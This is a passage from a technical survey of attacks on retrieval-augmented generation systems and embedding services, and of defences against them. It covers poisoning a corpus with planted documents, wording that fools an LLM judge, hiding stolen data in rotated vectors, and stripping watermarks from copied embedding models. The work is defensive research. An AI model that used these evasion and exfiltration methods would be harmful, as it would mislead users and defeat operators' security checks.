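Jin and colleagues tested the filter on six corpora, using PoisonedRAG with five planted documents per question. They also ran two adaptive versions of the attack. In one, a language model rewrote the planted documents to differ from each other as much as possible while keeping their meaning. In the other, the attacker knew every detail of the filter and the RAG system, and optimised each document to be close to the question but far from the other planted documents. The table gives averages over the six corpora. The results for the ordinary and adaptive attacks come from separate runs,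 so the figures are best compared within a row.

| Attack | Planted documents missed | Attack success without the filter | Attack success with the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, no access to the retriever | 5.7% | 52.7% | 8.3% |
| PoisonedRAG, full access to the retriever | 34.2% | 58.3% | 29.5% |
| Documents reworded to differ | 20.3% | 46.8% | 20.0% |
| Documents optimised to differ | 96.1% | 38.7% | 37.3% |

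Liu and colleagues take their figure of roughly 96% for adaptive poisoning from the last row. The filter made almost no difference to this attack, but evading the filter did lower the attack's success rate. With no filter in place, the ordinary full-access attack succeeded 48.8% of the time in the same run, about ten points more than the optimised one.

Jin and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the share of planted documents that the filter misses, but the limit depends on a number the attacker controls. Let s be the chance that two documents planted for the same question are similar enough to keep their link. Three documents form a clique only if all three links survive, so even if no genuine document gets in the way, the limit is

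$$1-s^{3}$$

This guarantees that the filter misses at most 27% of the planted documents when s = 0.9. When s = 0.3, the limit is 97%, so the filter could miss nearly all of them.

An operator could try to hide which embedding model the filter uses, since the optimised attack relies on knowing it. But the filter's miss rate depends heavily on the model. With Contriever-ms, the filter missed 9.6% of ordinary PoisonedRAG documents on Natural Questions, compared with 41.6% for Contriever and 92.6% for ANCE. Attackers can also evade the filter much more easily by planting only two documents per question. Two documents can't form a clique, so the filter never flags them as a group. Limiting the attack to two documents reduced its success from 42% to 29% on FiQA, a set of financial documents.

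CleanBase wrongly flags 1.9% of genuine documents on average. On Natural Questions the rate is 1.8%, or about 48,000 of the 2.68 million documents. This barely affected results on ordinary questions, because these corpora often repeat the same information. To measure the effect on questions that depend on flagged documents, Jin and colleagues had a language model write questions about documents that at least one of the three filters they compared had wrongly flagged. The retriever found the right document for 94% of these questions without a filter and for 85% with CleanBase. These averages understate the risk for a company whose warranty terms appear in only one document.

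The other two filters, PromptGuard and DataSentinel, check each document separately for commands aimed at the language model. PromptGuard flagged 28% of genuine documents. DataSentinel flagged 0.4% but missed more than 97% of PoisonedRAG documents, most likely because a false statement about a warranty contains no command.

### Claims that back each other up

Agreement between passages can also count in their favor. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Cordon-MAS*, divide the work among several language-model agents so that the one writing the answer never sees a retrieved passage. An extractor reads the passages and reduces each to short claims, such as "pump warranty, lasts, ten years", with a note of the source. An auditor, which sees only the claims, gives each one a risk score:

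$$R=I\,(1-S)$$

*I* measures how much the answer would change without the claim, and *S* is the share of claims from other documents about the same thing that agree with it. The auditor rejects any claim that scores above 0.65. A gate then checks whether the remaining claims are enough to answer the question, and a final agent writes the answer from them.

Suppose the only claims about the warranty are the planted ten years and the genuine two years. No other document supports the planted claim, so S = 0, and with an influence of 0.9 its risk is 0.9 and the auditor rejects it. Now suppose the attacker plants three passages that all state ten years. For each planted claim, two of the three claims from other documents agree, so S is 2/3, the risk is at most 0.3, and the claim passes. The genuine claim has no support, so the auditor will reject it if its influence exceeds 0.65.

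Yu and colleagues tested both situations. With a single planted document per question, the share of answers that endorsed the planted claim fell from 27.5% to 2.1% across five datasets. When the planted documents corroborated one another, they got past the auditor 70.3% of the time, the other figure Liu and colleagues quote. Documents that pass the audit don't always lead to a wrong answer, because the gate may still block it.

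The defence makes the system less useful to honest users. It refused to answer 40% of questions when nobody had attacked the corpus, perhaps partly because many true claims also appear in only one document. The answers it did give were more often right, so it still answered about 49% of all questions correctly, compared with 53% for an undefended system. The measurements are also noisy. On SciFact, a collection of scientific abstracts, the success rate of attacks on the undefended system ranged from 43% to 62% across the paper's experiments with the same language model.

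A simpler defence is to tell the generator to check the passages for contradictions and ignore anything suspicious. Yu and colleagues found that this reduced the attack's success only from 34% to 24% on two datasets. In some cases the model's reasoning mentioned a contradiction, but its answer still repeated the planted claim. They use this to argue for keeping the text away from the final agent.

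A defence can appear to work or fail depending on how many passages the attacker plants. TrustRAG removes suspicious passages from the search results for each question. With five planted documents per question, Jin and colleagues found that it cut the success rate of the PoisonedRAG attack without retriever access from 53% to 10%. Yu and colleagues used a different attack and planted only one document, which leaves no group to detect. TrustRAG reduced that attack's success rate only from 27.5% to 26.0%. TrustRAG also throws out good passages when there is no attack. In Jin and colleagues' tests, the share of ordinary questions for which at least one correct document survived fell from 66% to 55%, and the time per question more than doubled.

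CleanBase penalises passages that are worded alike, while the Cordon-MAS auditor rewards passages that make the same claim. An attacker facing both would want documents that make the same claim in different words, which a language model can write on request.

### Tracing a reported answer

When a planted passage gets through, the operator can still work backwards from the damage. Zhang and colleagues call their tracing system RAGForensics. It starts from a question and the wrong answer that a user reported, and works as follows:

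1. Run the question through the retriever again and take the top K passages.
2. Show each passage to a language model with the question and the reported answer. Ask whether the passage tries to induce that answer, regardless of whether the answer is true.
3. Set aside the passages that get a yes, and search the rest of the corpus again.
4. Stop once K passages have received a no.

In the pump example, a customer reports that the system promised a ten-year warranty. With K = 2, the first search returns the planted passage and the genuine terms, and the model flags only the planted passage. The next search returns the terms and the installation guide. The model doesn't flag the guide either, so the trace ends with one passage identified. The operator doesn't need a log of the passages originally retrieved, since the trace repeats the search. But the corpus may have changed since then, and an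 attacker may have withdrawn the passage, so the operator would be wise to keep dated copies of the corpus.

Zhang and colleagues tested the system on three attacks and three datasets, with 50 reported errors for each combination, five planted passages per question and K = 5. In every combination, it missed at most 3.2% of the planted passages and wrongly flagged at most 2.7% of the harmless ones. On Natural Questions, it did about as well with 40 planted passages per question.

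RAGForensics also tests two ways of deceiving the language model that judges passages. In one, each planted passage included a sentence claiming that the text would induce the correct answer. In the other, the passage contained both the correct answer and the false one. The passages still fooled an undefended system in 40 to 98% of cases, but the trace never missed more than 4.7% of them. This is encouraging, though both tricks use fixed wording. The attack that defeated CleanBase searched for text that would score well against the filter, and RAGForensics hasn't been tested against a similar search for text that fools its judge.

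The method also depends on the report being correct. The prompt instructs the model to ignore whether the answer is true, so if someone reports a correct answer as wrong, the trace will identify the genuine documents behind it. An operator who deletes whatever the trace finds would then remove genuine documents, which helps the attacker. An outdated but honest warranty page would get the same label as a planted one. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the system also can't trace attacks meant to produce random wrong answers, because the judge has no specific answer to match against the passages.

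### Why a cited source may not be the cause

Asking the system which passages it used would be easier. Zhang and colleagues changed the prompt so that the generator named its sources, then treated the sources named for each wrong answer as suspects. The method missed 17 to 33% of PoisonedRAG passages, depending on the dataset and the version of the attack. A citation is more text from the generator and may not match the passages that shaped the answer.

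Some of these misses may occur because several planted passages make the same claim. If there are five, the generator can rely on one and accurately cite only that one. But an operator who deletes only the cited passage leaves four in the corpus, and the next customer will get the same wrong answer.

Repetition also defeats the obvious causal test of removing one passage at a time to see whether the answer changes. When five passages repeat the claim, removing any one of them leaves the answer the same, so no single passage appears to be responsible. Removing all five together would reveal the cause, which is why Zhang and colleagues define the responsible passages as a set.

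Matching words is no better. Flagging every retrieved passage that contained the key words of the wrong answer caught nearly all the passages from the version of PoisonedRAG without retriever access, but it also flagged 34% of the harmless results on Natural Questions and 49% on MS MARCO. For example, if the wrong answer is that a pump's warranty lasts ten years, this method could also flag an installation guide that recommends replacing the pump after ten years.

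The judge in RAGForensics assesses a passage's content, so its verdict alone doesn't establish that the passage caused the answer either. The operator can test the verdict by removing the flagged passages and asking the question again. If the answer changes, those passages were probably responsible. If the same wrong answer comes back, Zhang and colleagues conclude that the error came from the language model. That conclusion is safe only if the trace found every planted passage, because one it missed could produce the same result. The no-documents check from *Who Taught the Lie?* avoids this problem.

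When an error comes from the model, Zhang and colleagues use the attackers' technique to correct it. They add a correct passage to the corpus, together with text that makes the retriever return it for the question that produced the error.

Liu and colleagues also describe methods that use the generator's internal states to check an answer's source. These methods could give more direct evidence than a citation, but an operator who rents the generator from another company usually can't see those states.

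### Hiding data in stored vectors

CleanBase computes fresh vectors from the text, and RAGForensics analyzes the text, so neither would detect altered vectors in the store. Wanger's main example is an engineer who can add documents to a company's RAG system and read its backups, but can't take confidential files out because security software scans them. The engineer hides the data in the vectors, and an accomplice recovers it from a backup.

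The method takes two entries of a vector, treats them as a point on a plane, and rotates the point by an angle that encodes the data. Encoding 2 bits per pair takes four angles, so 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees could stand for 00, 01, 10 and 11. To hide 01 in the pair (0.6, 0.8), the engineer rotates it by 90 degrees to get (−0.8, 0.6). The accomplice compares this with the original vector, sees that the direction has changed from 53 to 143 degrees, and reads off 01. Because the accomplice needs a copy of the original, the scheme works best with documents that the attackers wrote themselves.

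Each entry belongs to at most one pair, so a vector with d entries and b bits per pair can hold at most

$$C=\left\lfloor\frac{d}{2}\right\rfloor b\ \text{bits}$$

where the half brackets mean rounding down. For d = 1,536 and b = 10, there are 768 pairs and 1,024 possible angles for each, which gives 7,680 bits, or 960 bytes. That is roughly half a page of plain text per vector.

Filling a vector to this limit makes it useless for search. A pair turned by a random angle contributes nothing, on average, to the similarity between the old vector and the new one. If the attacker turns K pairs, the similarity is therefore about

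$$\cos\approx 1-\frac{2K}{d}$$

which reaches zero when K = 768. To keep the similarity above 0.7, the attacker can turn about 230 pairs, enough for roughly 290 bytes. (Wanger gives these figures for vectors of 3,072 entries, but the formula allows about 460 pairs there, and the paper's experiments agree with the formula.)

Small rotations of the stored vectors are hard to detect. A rotation doesn't change a vector's length, and applying the same rotation to every vector also preserves the similarities between them. The vectors only shift slightly in position, by much less than the normal spread of the corpus. Wanger tested rotations of up to 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees) on five embedding models, and the two detectors did no better than chance, with AUCs between 0.496 and 0.508. Tests on larger medical and question-and-answer collections gave the same result.

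Larger payloads are easier to detect. On real embeddings with 3,072 entries, the one-class SVM's AUC was about 0.6 for a 64-byte payload, 0.9 for 256 bytes and 1.00 for 512 bytes. Wanger also ran the test with 768-entry vectors and far more training data, and the AUC for 64 bytes rose to between 0.83 and 0.92. Wanger attributes the increase to the extra data, but the same payload also rotates a 768-entry vector further than a 3,072-entry one. When the vectors in the two experiments were rotated by similar amounts, the AUCs were about the same, so the amount of rotation seems to matter more than the amount of training data.

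### What a signature on a vector proves

Statistical tests miss small changes, so Wanger's signature scheme, VectorPin, uses an exact test. It attaches a short record called a pin to each vector. The pin contains the name of the embedding model, the time, a hash of the source text, and a hash of the vector. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if the data changes at all. The embedding service signs the pin with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it.

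To verify a passage, the operator checks the signature, hashes the stored vector and text again, and compares the results with the pin. If an attacker has rotated even one pair of the vector's entries by a fraction of a degree, the hash won't match. This guarantee follows from the design, so Wanger doesn't present it as an experimental result.

VectorPin never recomputes the vector, so it doesn't need the kind of tolerance that Feretzakis and Papaspyridis exploited on offline devices. But it also doesn't check whether the vector came from the text. The pin shows only that the key holder paired the two.

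Because the check requires an exact match, it would reject the approximate vectors that some vector stores keep to save space, even if nobody had tampered with them. Wanger also allows a faster check that verifies only the signature when a question comes in and leaves the vector for a later audit. An altered vector would pass the faster check, so the system could use it until the audit.

Wanger describes integrity checks of this kind as a control that "closes the demonstrated attack class", but this holds only for changes made after signing. The engineer in the main example can write to the pipeline that produces the vectors, so they can alter a vector before it is signed and get a valid pin for the altered version. Wanger recommends that the embedding service sign each vector as soon as the model produces it, using a key that no other part of the system can reach. The protection then depends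 on keeping the engineer out of that service.

Valid pins can also end up in the wrong place. Someone with write access could copy last year's warranty terms from an archive into the live corpus, along with their vector and pin, and everything would verify. The operator can prevent this by including the collection and record number in the signed data, but version 1 of the protocol makes these fields optional.

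Signatures don't protect against the attacks in the previous section. A contributor can submit a passage that falsely promises a ten-year warranty without altering any vectors. The embedding service processes the passage like any other and signs the result, so the pin shows only that nobody has changed the text since. The pin could still help after a trace, because it shows when the passage was signed. If the operator also puts the contributor's account name in the pin's optional fields, the pin would show who submitted the passage.

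Signatures also do not help an owner whose corpus is stolen. A pin is useful only to someone who checks it, and the thief has no reason to. The thief can also delete the pins, or take only the text and run it through another embedding model, which produces new vectors that the owner never signed.

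## How can a provider mark the embeddings it sells?

Signatures can't protect an embedding provider against model extraction either. The thief trains a copy of the model on the purchased vectors and sells access to it. The thief doesn't need to keep the vectors, so the provider has no stolen file to check.

A copy of an embedding model tends to reproduce any pattern in the vectors it was trained on, including one the provider added on purpose. The provider can't tell a thief from an honest customer at the time of sale, so it has to mark every customer's vectors and keep the mark weak enough that they stay useful. Four schemes from 2023 and 2024 defined this problem, and most of them were designed in response to an attack on an earlier one.

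### Trigger words and a secret vector

Peng and colleagues designed EmbMarker, the first scheme for this purpose. The provider picks 20 trigger words that each appear in 0.5 to 1% of the texts in a general corpus. Rarer words would seldom appear in the thief's texts, so the copy would never learn the pattern. More common words would mark so many vectors that a thief might notice. The provider also picks a secret target vector t.

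When a customer sends a text, the provider counts the distinct trigger words in it and sets the weight of the mark:

$$Q=\frac{\min(\text{number of triggers},\,m)}{m}$$

Here m is the number of triggers that gives the mark its full weight, which Peng and colleagues set at 4. If e is the text's true vector, the customer receives

$$e'=\frac{(1-Q)\,e+Q\,t}{\lVert(1-Q)\,e+Q\,t\rVert}$$

Suppose a question about the pump warranty has the vector (0.8, 0.6) and the target is (−0.6, 0.8), at right angles to it. With one trigger word, Q is 0.25 and the mixture is (0.45, 0.65), which becomes (0.57, 0.82) when scaled to length 1.

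| Trigger words in the text | Weight of the mark | Similarity to the true vector | Similarity to the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.95 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

Most texts contain no triggers, and most of the rest contain only one, so few customers see a large change in their embeddings. If a single trigger gave the mark its full weight, about 1% of vectors would equal the target.

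To test a suspect service, the provider sends it two sets of short texts. Each text in set B is a string of four trigger words, and each text in set N is a string of four other words. The provider then compares how close the two sets of returned vectors are to the target:

$$\Delta_{\cos}=\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{x\in B}\cos(x,t)-\frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{x\in N}\cos(x,t)$$

A service that never learned from the marked vectors should give a difference near zero. The p-value comes from the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares the share of texts in each set that fall below a given similarity value and takes the largest gap across all values. If 90% of the ordinary texts fall below 0.25 but only 20% of the trigger texts do, the gap there is 0.7. A larger gap gives a smaller p-value, down to a minimum that depends on the number of texts. With 20 in each set, the minimum is about 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹, reached when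 the two sets don't overlap.

Peng and colleagues used OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002 as the provider's model and built the copy on BERT. They ran the theft on four text collections: SST2 (labelled by sentiment), MIND and AG News (both news), and Enron Spam (email). The difference in similarity ranged from 4.1 percentage points on SST2 to 12.9 on AG News, and the p-value was below 0.00001 on all four. Copies of the unmarked model gave differences of less than 0.8 points in either direction. To measure the harm to customers, they trained a classifier on the vectors for each collection, and the mark changed its accuracy by at most 0.2 points.

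A thief can defeat the basic test by moving the last number in every vector to the front. This leaves all the similarities between vectors unchanged, so the copy is just as useful, but its vectors no longer line up with the target. Peng and colleagues therefore suggest using the embedding of a secret text as the target. The provider asks the suspect service to embed that text, and the service returns the target shifted in the same way as its other vectors. This version still gave differences of 2.5 to 8.6 points after a shift.

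### Finding the direction that marked vectors share

EmbMarker pulls every marked vector towards the same point, which gives a thief a pattern to look for. *WARDEN* (Shetty, Teng and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack called CSE (clustering, selection and elimination) that cleans the watermark from the purchased vectors before training the copy.

1. **Clustering.** The thief sorts the vectors into 20 groups with k-means, so that the next step compares pairs only within a group.
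2. **Selection.** The thief embeds the same texts with a free model that has no mark, then ranks the pairs in each group by similarity under both models. A pair that ranks much higher in the purchased vectors is suspicious. For example, a warranty notice and a payroll memo might rank 900th out of 1,000 pairs under the free model but 300th in the purchased vectors, because each contains a trigger word.
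3. **Elimination.** The thief computes the principal components of the suspicious vectors, which are the main directions they share, and removes the top 50 from every purchased vector.

To remove a direction c of length 1 from a vector e, the thief subtracts the part of e that lies along c and rescales the result:

$$u=e-(c\cdot e)\,c$$

In the pump example, the marked vector is (0.57, 0.82). If the thief has recovered the target direction (−0.6, 0.8), the marked vector's component along that direction is 0.32, and subtracting this component leaves (0.76, 0.57). Scaled to length 1, this is (0.8, 0.6), the true vector. The recovery is exact only because the target was at right angles to the true vector. Otherwise, the thief also loses some of the meaning that lay along the target direction.

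The table shows what the attack did to EmbMarker, with the value before the attack followed by the value after it.

| Dataset | Difference in similarity (points) | p-value | Classifier accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 | 3.56 / 0.99 | below 0.001 / above 0.04 | 93.1% / 90.5% |
| MIND | 4.69 / 0.55 | below 10⁻⁶ / above 0.21 | 77.2% / 75.5% |
| AG News | 12.76 / 0.27 | below 10⁻⁹ / above 0.22 | 93.5% / 92.9% |
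| Enron Spam | 5.93 / 0.59 | below 10⁻⁶ / above 0.62 | 94.6% / 95.6% |

At Peng and colleagues' threshold of 0.005, the provider would have missed all four copies. Some combination of the thief's 50 directions matches the secret target with over 99% similarity.

A thief doesn't know whether the vectors contain a mark, so they may run the attack on vectors that have none. Shetty and colleagues also tested this case and describe the loss of quality as minor. That description fits three of the datasets, but accuracy on SST2 fell from 93.4% to 87.0%.

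### Several secret directions

WARDEN is the same team's answer to their own attack. The provider divides the trigger words into R groups and gives each group its own secret vector:

$$e'=\mathrm{Norm}\!\left(\Big(1-\sum_{r=1}^{R}\lambda_r\Big)e+\sum_{r=1}^{R}\lambda_r w_r\right)$$

Here w_r is the secret vector for group r, λ_r is the weight set by that group's triggers in the text, and Norm means scaling to length 1. The provider tests each secret vector separately and accuses the suspect if any test is positive, so the thief now has to find and remove all the vectors.

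Chen, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Aware Localized Watermarking for Copyright Protection in Embedding-as-a-Service*, quote WARDEN's figures for how well CSE recovers the secret vectors. The similarity between the recovered and true vectors is 0.990 with two directions and 0.953 with five. If the similarity is c, the share of the mark that survives removal is 1 − c², or about 2% with two directions and 9% with five. Shetty and colleagues found that adding directions let the provider detect copies again after CSE. Removing more components made the attack work again in some cases, but greatly reduced accuracy.

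More directions also mean more chances to accuse an innocent company. WARDEN reports the smallest of its R p-values. If the tests were independent and each had a false positive rate of α, the chance of at least one false positive would be

$$1-(1-\alpha)^R$$

With ten directions, this is 40% at a threshold of 0.05. The provider could correct for this by dividing the threshold by R, which here gives 0.005 and lowers the 40% to about 5%.

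Shetty and colleagues warn of another problem that this correction wouldn't solve. When the number of secret vectors, R, is large, some may be close in meaning to the trigger words, so an innocent model would also place the trigger texts nearer to them. In their tests on unmarked models, the p-value became unreliable when R was large, and Chen and colleagues note that some of the false positives occurred with only three vectors. Shetty and colleagues found the difference in average similarity more dependable than the p-value, and they advise providers to run trials before choosing R.

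### Rewording the texts

A trigger word works only if it is in the text the provider receives. *WET* (Shetty, Xu and Lau, 2024) describes an attack in which the thief rewords each text several times, buys an embedding for each version, and trains the copy on the average of those embeddings. Rewording replaces some triggers and occasionally introduces new ones, so the versions of a text rarely all carry the mark.

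Their simplified calculation shows why averaging weakens the mark. Suppose each word has a 0.5% chance of being a trigger and a single trigger gives the mark its full weight. The chance that a 50-word text carries the mark is

$$1-0.995^{50}\approx 0.22$$

If the thief averages five independent versions, the mark keeps more than 40% of its weight only when at least three of them contain a trigger, which has about an 8% chance of happening. The chance that all five do is about 1 in 2,000. The average amount of mark across the collection stays the same, but it is spread thinly over many vectors instead of being concentrated in those with triggers. This makes it harder for the copy to learn the link between the mark and the trigger words.

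This dilution is weaker for long texts. A 200-word text has a 63% chance of containing a trigger, and the average of five versions keeps more than 40% of the mark about three-quarters of the time.

The researchers measured detection by AUC, here the chance that a randomly chosen trigger text is closer to the target than a randomly chosen ordinary text. The table gives AUCs in percent, with GPT-3.5 doing the rewording. The last column gives the AUC after the same attack on an unmarked model.

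| Dataset | EmbMarker before / after | WARDEN before / after | No mark, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enron Spam | 93.5 / 49.8 | 97.4 / 68.9 | 57.3 |
| SST2 | 95.0 / 68.2 | 86.8 / 75.9 | 70.8 |
| MIND | 93.1 / 67.8 | 98.1 / 79.4 | 70.8 |
| AG News | 100 / 99.2 | 100 / 100 | 88.5 |

The attack reduced the thief's accuracy by less than two points. It weakened EmbMarker's signal to about the level of an unmarked model on three datasets and left WARDEN's somewhat above that level. It failed on AG News, whose texts are about four times as long as those in SST2, but a thief can choose shorter texts.

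The last column also supports WARDEN's warning about false positives. An innocent model should have an AUC of about 50%, but the AUC on AG News was 88.5%, presumably because the trigger words are closer in meaning to the target than the ordinary words are. A provider that expected 50% would wrongly take this result as strong evidence of copying.

The choice of rewording tool matters too. On MIND, translating the texts into another language and back lowered WARDEN's AUC only from 98.1% to 97.8%. The averaging appears to be essential, because the AUC stayed above 96% on every dataset when the thief used the reworded texts as extra training data without averaging them.

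### Marking every vector

WET, the scheme that Shetty and colleagues proposed in response, has no triggers. The provider multiplies every vector by a secret matrix T and returns only the result, scaled to length 1. To test a suspect service, the provider multiplies a returned vector by the inverse of the matrix (a pseudoinverse if T isn't square) and compares the result with the true vector for the same text:

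$$e'=\frac{Te}{\lVert Te\rVert},\qquad \hat e=T^{+}e'$$

Suppose the secret matrix is

$$T=\begin{pmatrix}0.1&0.9\\0.9&0.1\end{pmatrix}$$

The installation guide's true vector is (1, 0), and the customer receives a vector in the direction (0.1, 0.9). If a copy returns the same direction, undoing the matrix gives (1, 0), which has a similarity of 1 to the true vector. If an innocent service returned (1, 0), the same step would give (−0.125, 1.125), which has a similarity of −0.11.

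Averaging doesn't remove this mark because multiplication by a matrix is linear, so the average of the transformed vectors equals the transformed average. Scaling each vector to length 1 only changes its weight in the average. In the researchers' tests, the AUC for distinguishing copies marked with the right matrix from copies marked with a different one was 100% on all four datasets, with or without rewording, and a single test text was enough. Classifier accuracy was about the same as with WARDEN. Adding enough noise to the vectors to cut accuracy on Enron Spam to 84% still left the AUC at 100%.

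Each row of the matrix contains the same 25 random weights as the row above, shifted by one place. This makes the matrix easy to invert, but it also lets a thief who recovers one row work out the rest.

The transformation also changes the similarities that search depends on. In the example, the similarity between the warranty question (0.8, 0.6) and the installation guide rises from 0.80 to 0.85. Shetty and colleagues tested only simple classification and acknowledge that retrieval still needs testing.

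### A different place in each vector

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Robust and Minimally Invasive Watermarking for EaaS*, went back to trigger words but tried to leave CSE no shared direction to find. Their scheme is called ESpeW, for embedding-specific watermark. When a text contains a trigger, the provider finds the 20% of positions in its vector with the smallest absolute values and overwrites them with the target's values at those positions:

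$$e'_i=\begin{cases}t_i & \text{if position } i \text{ is one of those chosen}\\ e_i & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The provider then scales the vector to length 1. Suppose a vector is (0.7, 0.1, −0.5, 0.4, 0.3) and the target is (0.3, 0.5, 0.4, −0.1, 0.7). Since 20% of five entries is one, the provider replaces only the entry closest to zero. This is the second, which changes from 0.1 to 0.5 and raises the similarity to the target from 0.23 to 0.39. In another text's vector, the entry closest to zero might be the fourth, which would become −0.1. Both vectors move closer to the target, but the provider changes a different position in each.

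Wang and colleagues describe the scheme as altering embeddings by less than 1%, based on an average similarity of about 0.99 between the marked and true vectors. The scheme overwrites about 20% of the entries, or roughly 307 of the 1,536 in an ada-002 vector. The similarity stays high because those entries were small to begin with.

The researchers tested CSE at several strengths against ESpeW, EmbMarker and WARDEN with five directions. After CSE removed 50 components, ESpeW was still detectable on all four datasets, with p-values of 10⁻¹⁰ or close to the lowest possible with 20 texts per set. WARDEN's p-values were above 0.08 on all four, and EmbMarker was clearly detectable only on AG News. Removing 1,000 components didn't hide ESpeW either, although it cut accuracy on SST2 to 74%.

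Stronger cleaning with CSE made ESpeW easier to detect. In one test without CSE, the average similarity to the target was 0.94 for trigger texts and 0.83 for ordinary texts. Both were high because all of this model's embeddings point in broadly similar directions. Removing 50 components with CSE took out most of what the embeddings had in common. The averages fell to 0.67 and 0.05, so the gap grew from 0.11 to 0.62.

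Wang and colleagues also designed an attack on their own scheme. Overwritten positions take their values from the same target, so a thief can look for values that turn up unusually often at each position and set them to zero. The attack raised the p-value above 0.001 only after it cut the similarity between the cleaned vectors and the originals to 0.65. In 100,000 trials on unmarked models, the false positive rate was below 1 in 10,000.

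### Retests by rival designers

*From Essence to Defense* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) and Chen and colleagues (2026) each propose a newer scheme and retest the older ones, again with ada-002 as the provider's model and BERT as the base of the copy. The 2025 team is not the one that reproduced HotFlip. The table shows whether the provider could still detect the copy on all four datasets at a threshold of 0.05.

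| Attack | Year of retest | EmbMarker | WARDEN | ESpeW | WET |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSE | 2025 | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| CSE | 2026 | Not tested | No | Yes | Yes |
| Rewording and averaging | 2026 | Not tested | No | No | Yes |
| Shifting every vector by 100 positions | 2026 | Not tested | Yes | Yes | No |
| Reducing the number of dimensions | 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Screening the provider's test queries | 2025 | No | No | No | Yes |

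The two teams disagree about whether CSE defeats ESpeW. Li and colleagues found that it did on at least two datasets, while Chen and colleagues measured p-values below 10⁻⁸ on all four. They may have tested slightly different things. The average similarity between ESpeW's marked vectors and the true ones was about 92% in the 2025 paper and 97% in the 2026 one, compared with the 99% that Wang and colleagues reported. Li and colleagues also trained the copy for three passes through the data, while Wang and colleagues trained it for ten, and longer training gives the copy more time to pick up a weak mark. WARDEN's one failure against CSE in the 2026 paper was on MIND.

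Tests of rewording also gave different results. Wang and colleagues found that ESpeW survived rewording on SST2, with p-values below 10⁻⁹. But they kept only rewordings whose embeddings had a similarity of at least 0.90 to the original, which probably left many trigger words in place. When Chen and colleagues set the limit at 0.80, the p-value on SST2 rose above 0.11, so the watermark was no longer detectable there, though it remained detectable on the other three datasets.

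The screening attack interferes with the provider's test for the watermark rather than removing the watermark. Customers are unlikely to send a string of four trigger words, so Li and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise such queries and had the stolen service return random vectors for them. All three trigger-based schemes failed against this attack. A provider could try hiding the triggers in natural sentences, but the stolen service's response would probably be weaker. These schemes also respond to words regardless of what the text means. The semantic perturbation attack in *Your Semantic-Independent Watermark is Fragile* (2024) exploits this weakness, and later schemes such as *RegionMarker* try to remove it by tying the watermark to meaning.

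WET's results are the most consistent. It survived CSE in both retests by designers of rival watermarks, which is better evidence than a designer's own test because rivals have an incentive to find failures. But a thief can defeat WET very easily by shifting the positions of the values in each embedding, which caused no measurable loss of accuracy and raised the p-values above 0.7. The provider could try undoing all 1,536 possible shifts, but if the thief shuffles the positions in an arbitrary order, there are far too many possibilities to check.

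All these papers tested usefulness mainly through classification, which shows little about how a mark would affect a RAG system. In the pump example, suppose the warranty question contains two of EmbMarker's trigger words. Its vector moves from (0.8, 0.6) to (0.14, 0.99). The warranty terms still come first, with a similarity of 0.88, but the installation guide drops from 0.80 to 0.14 and the staff holiday calendar rises from 0 to 0.71. With k = 2, the generator would receive the holiday calendar instead of the guide. Two triggers in one question should be rare, and real vectors wouldn't move this far, but smaller changes of the same kind could easily have no effect on the results of a classifier that sorts texts into a few broad categories.

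## Does tying the mark to meaning make it harder to remove?

Trigger-word schemes ignore meaning, so EmbMarker mixes the same secret vector into "happy day" and "sad day" if "day" is a trigger word. A thief can use this to find the marked vectors without knowing the trigger words.

### Finding the vectors that move too little

*Your Semantic-Independent Watermark is Fragile* introduced the semantic perturbation attack, which adds text to an input and measures how far its vector moves. Adding an unrelated sentence moves an unmarked vector a long way. A marked vector moves less because part of it is the secret target, which the added text doesn't change.

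Suppose a thief adds a sentence about football to a warranty notice, and the true vectors before and after have a similarity of c. If the target is at right angles to both and the mark has weight Q, the vectors that the thief receives have a similarity of

$$\frac{(1-Q)^2c+Q^2}{(1-Q)^2+Q^2}$$

With c = 0.40, the similarity is 0.40 for a notice with no trigger words, 0.46 for one with a single trigger (Q = 0.25) and 0.70 for one with two (Q = 0.5). The single-trigger difference is small, so the attack combines several measurements:

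1. Buy an embedding for each text in the collection.
2. Use a small free embedding model to find ten passages that differ most in meaning from the text. Add each passage to the end of the text and buy embeddings for the ten longer versions.
3. Measure how spread out the 11 vectors are, by adding up their variance along their main directions.
4. Plot this spread for every text. Marked texts form a second peak at the low end, so set a cutoff in the dip between the peaks and delete everything below it.
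5. Train the copy on the remaining texts and their original vectors.

The thief adds text instead of replacing words because a replacement might remove a trigger. They need only the free model, a collection of ordinary text and black-box access to the service. The main cost is buying 11 embeddings per text instead of one.

The researchers tested the attack on 5,000 texts from each of the usual four datasets, again with ada-002 as the provider's model. The table lists percentages for EmbMarker first and WARDEN second.

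| Dataset | Marked texts deleted | Unmarked texts deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Enron Spam | 91.5 / 92.9 | 1.3 / 2.1 |
| SST2 | 95.7 / 95.7 | 2.3 / 2.3 |
| MIND | 100 / 84.2 | 0 / 1.2 |
| AG News | 97.7 / 96.9 | 19.6 / 20.2 |

The abstract's figure of "more than 95%" holds for five of the eight combinations. On AG News, the attack deleted about 30% of all texts, and more than half of them were unmarked. The thief lost little by this, because accuracy never fell by more than two points. The attack also worked on AG News's long texts, where rewording had failed.

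After the attack, p-values were around 0.1 for EmbMarker and 0.01 for WARDEN. A provider using Peng and colleagues' threshold of 0.005 would miss copying in both cases, but one using 0.05, as most newer papers do, might still detect it with WARDEN. The researchers didn't test ESpeW or WET. Deleting marked vectors couldn't help against WET, which marks every vector. As a remedy, the researchers suggest a mark that depends on the text's meaning, but they don't build one.

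### Regions in place of trigger words

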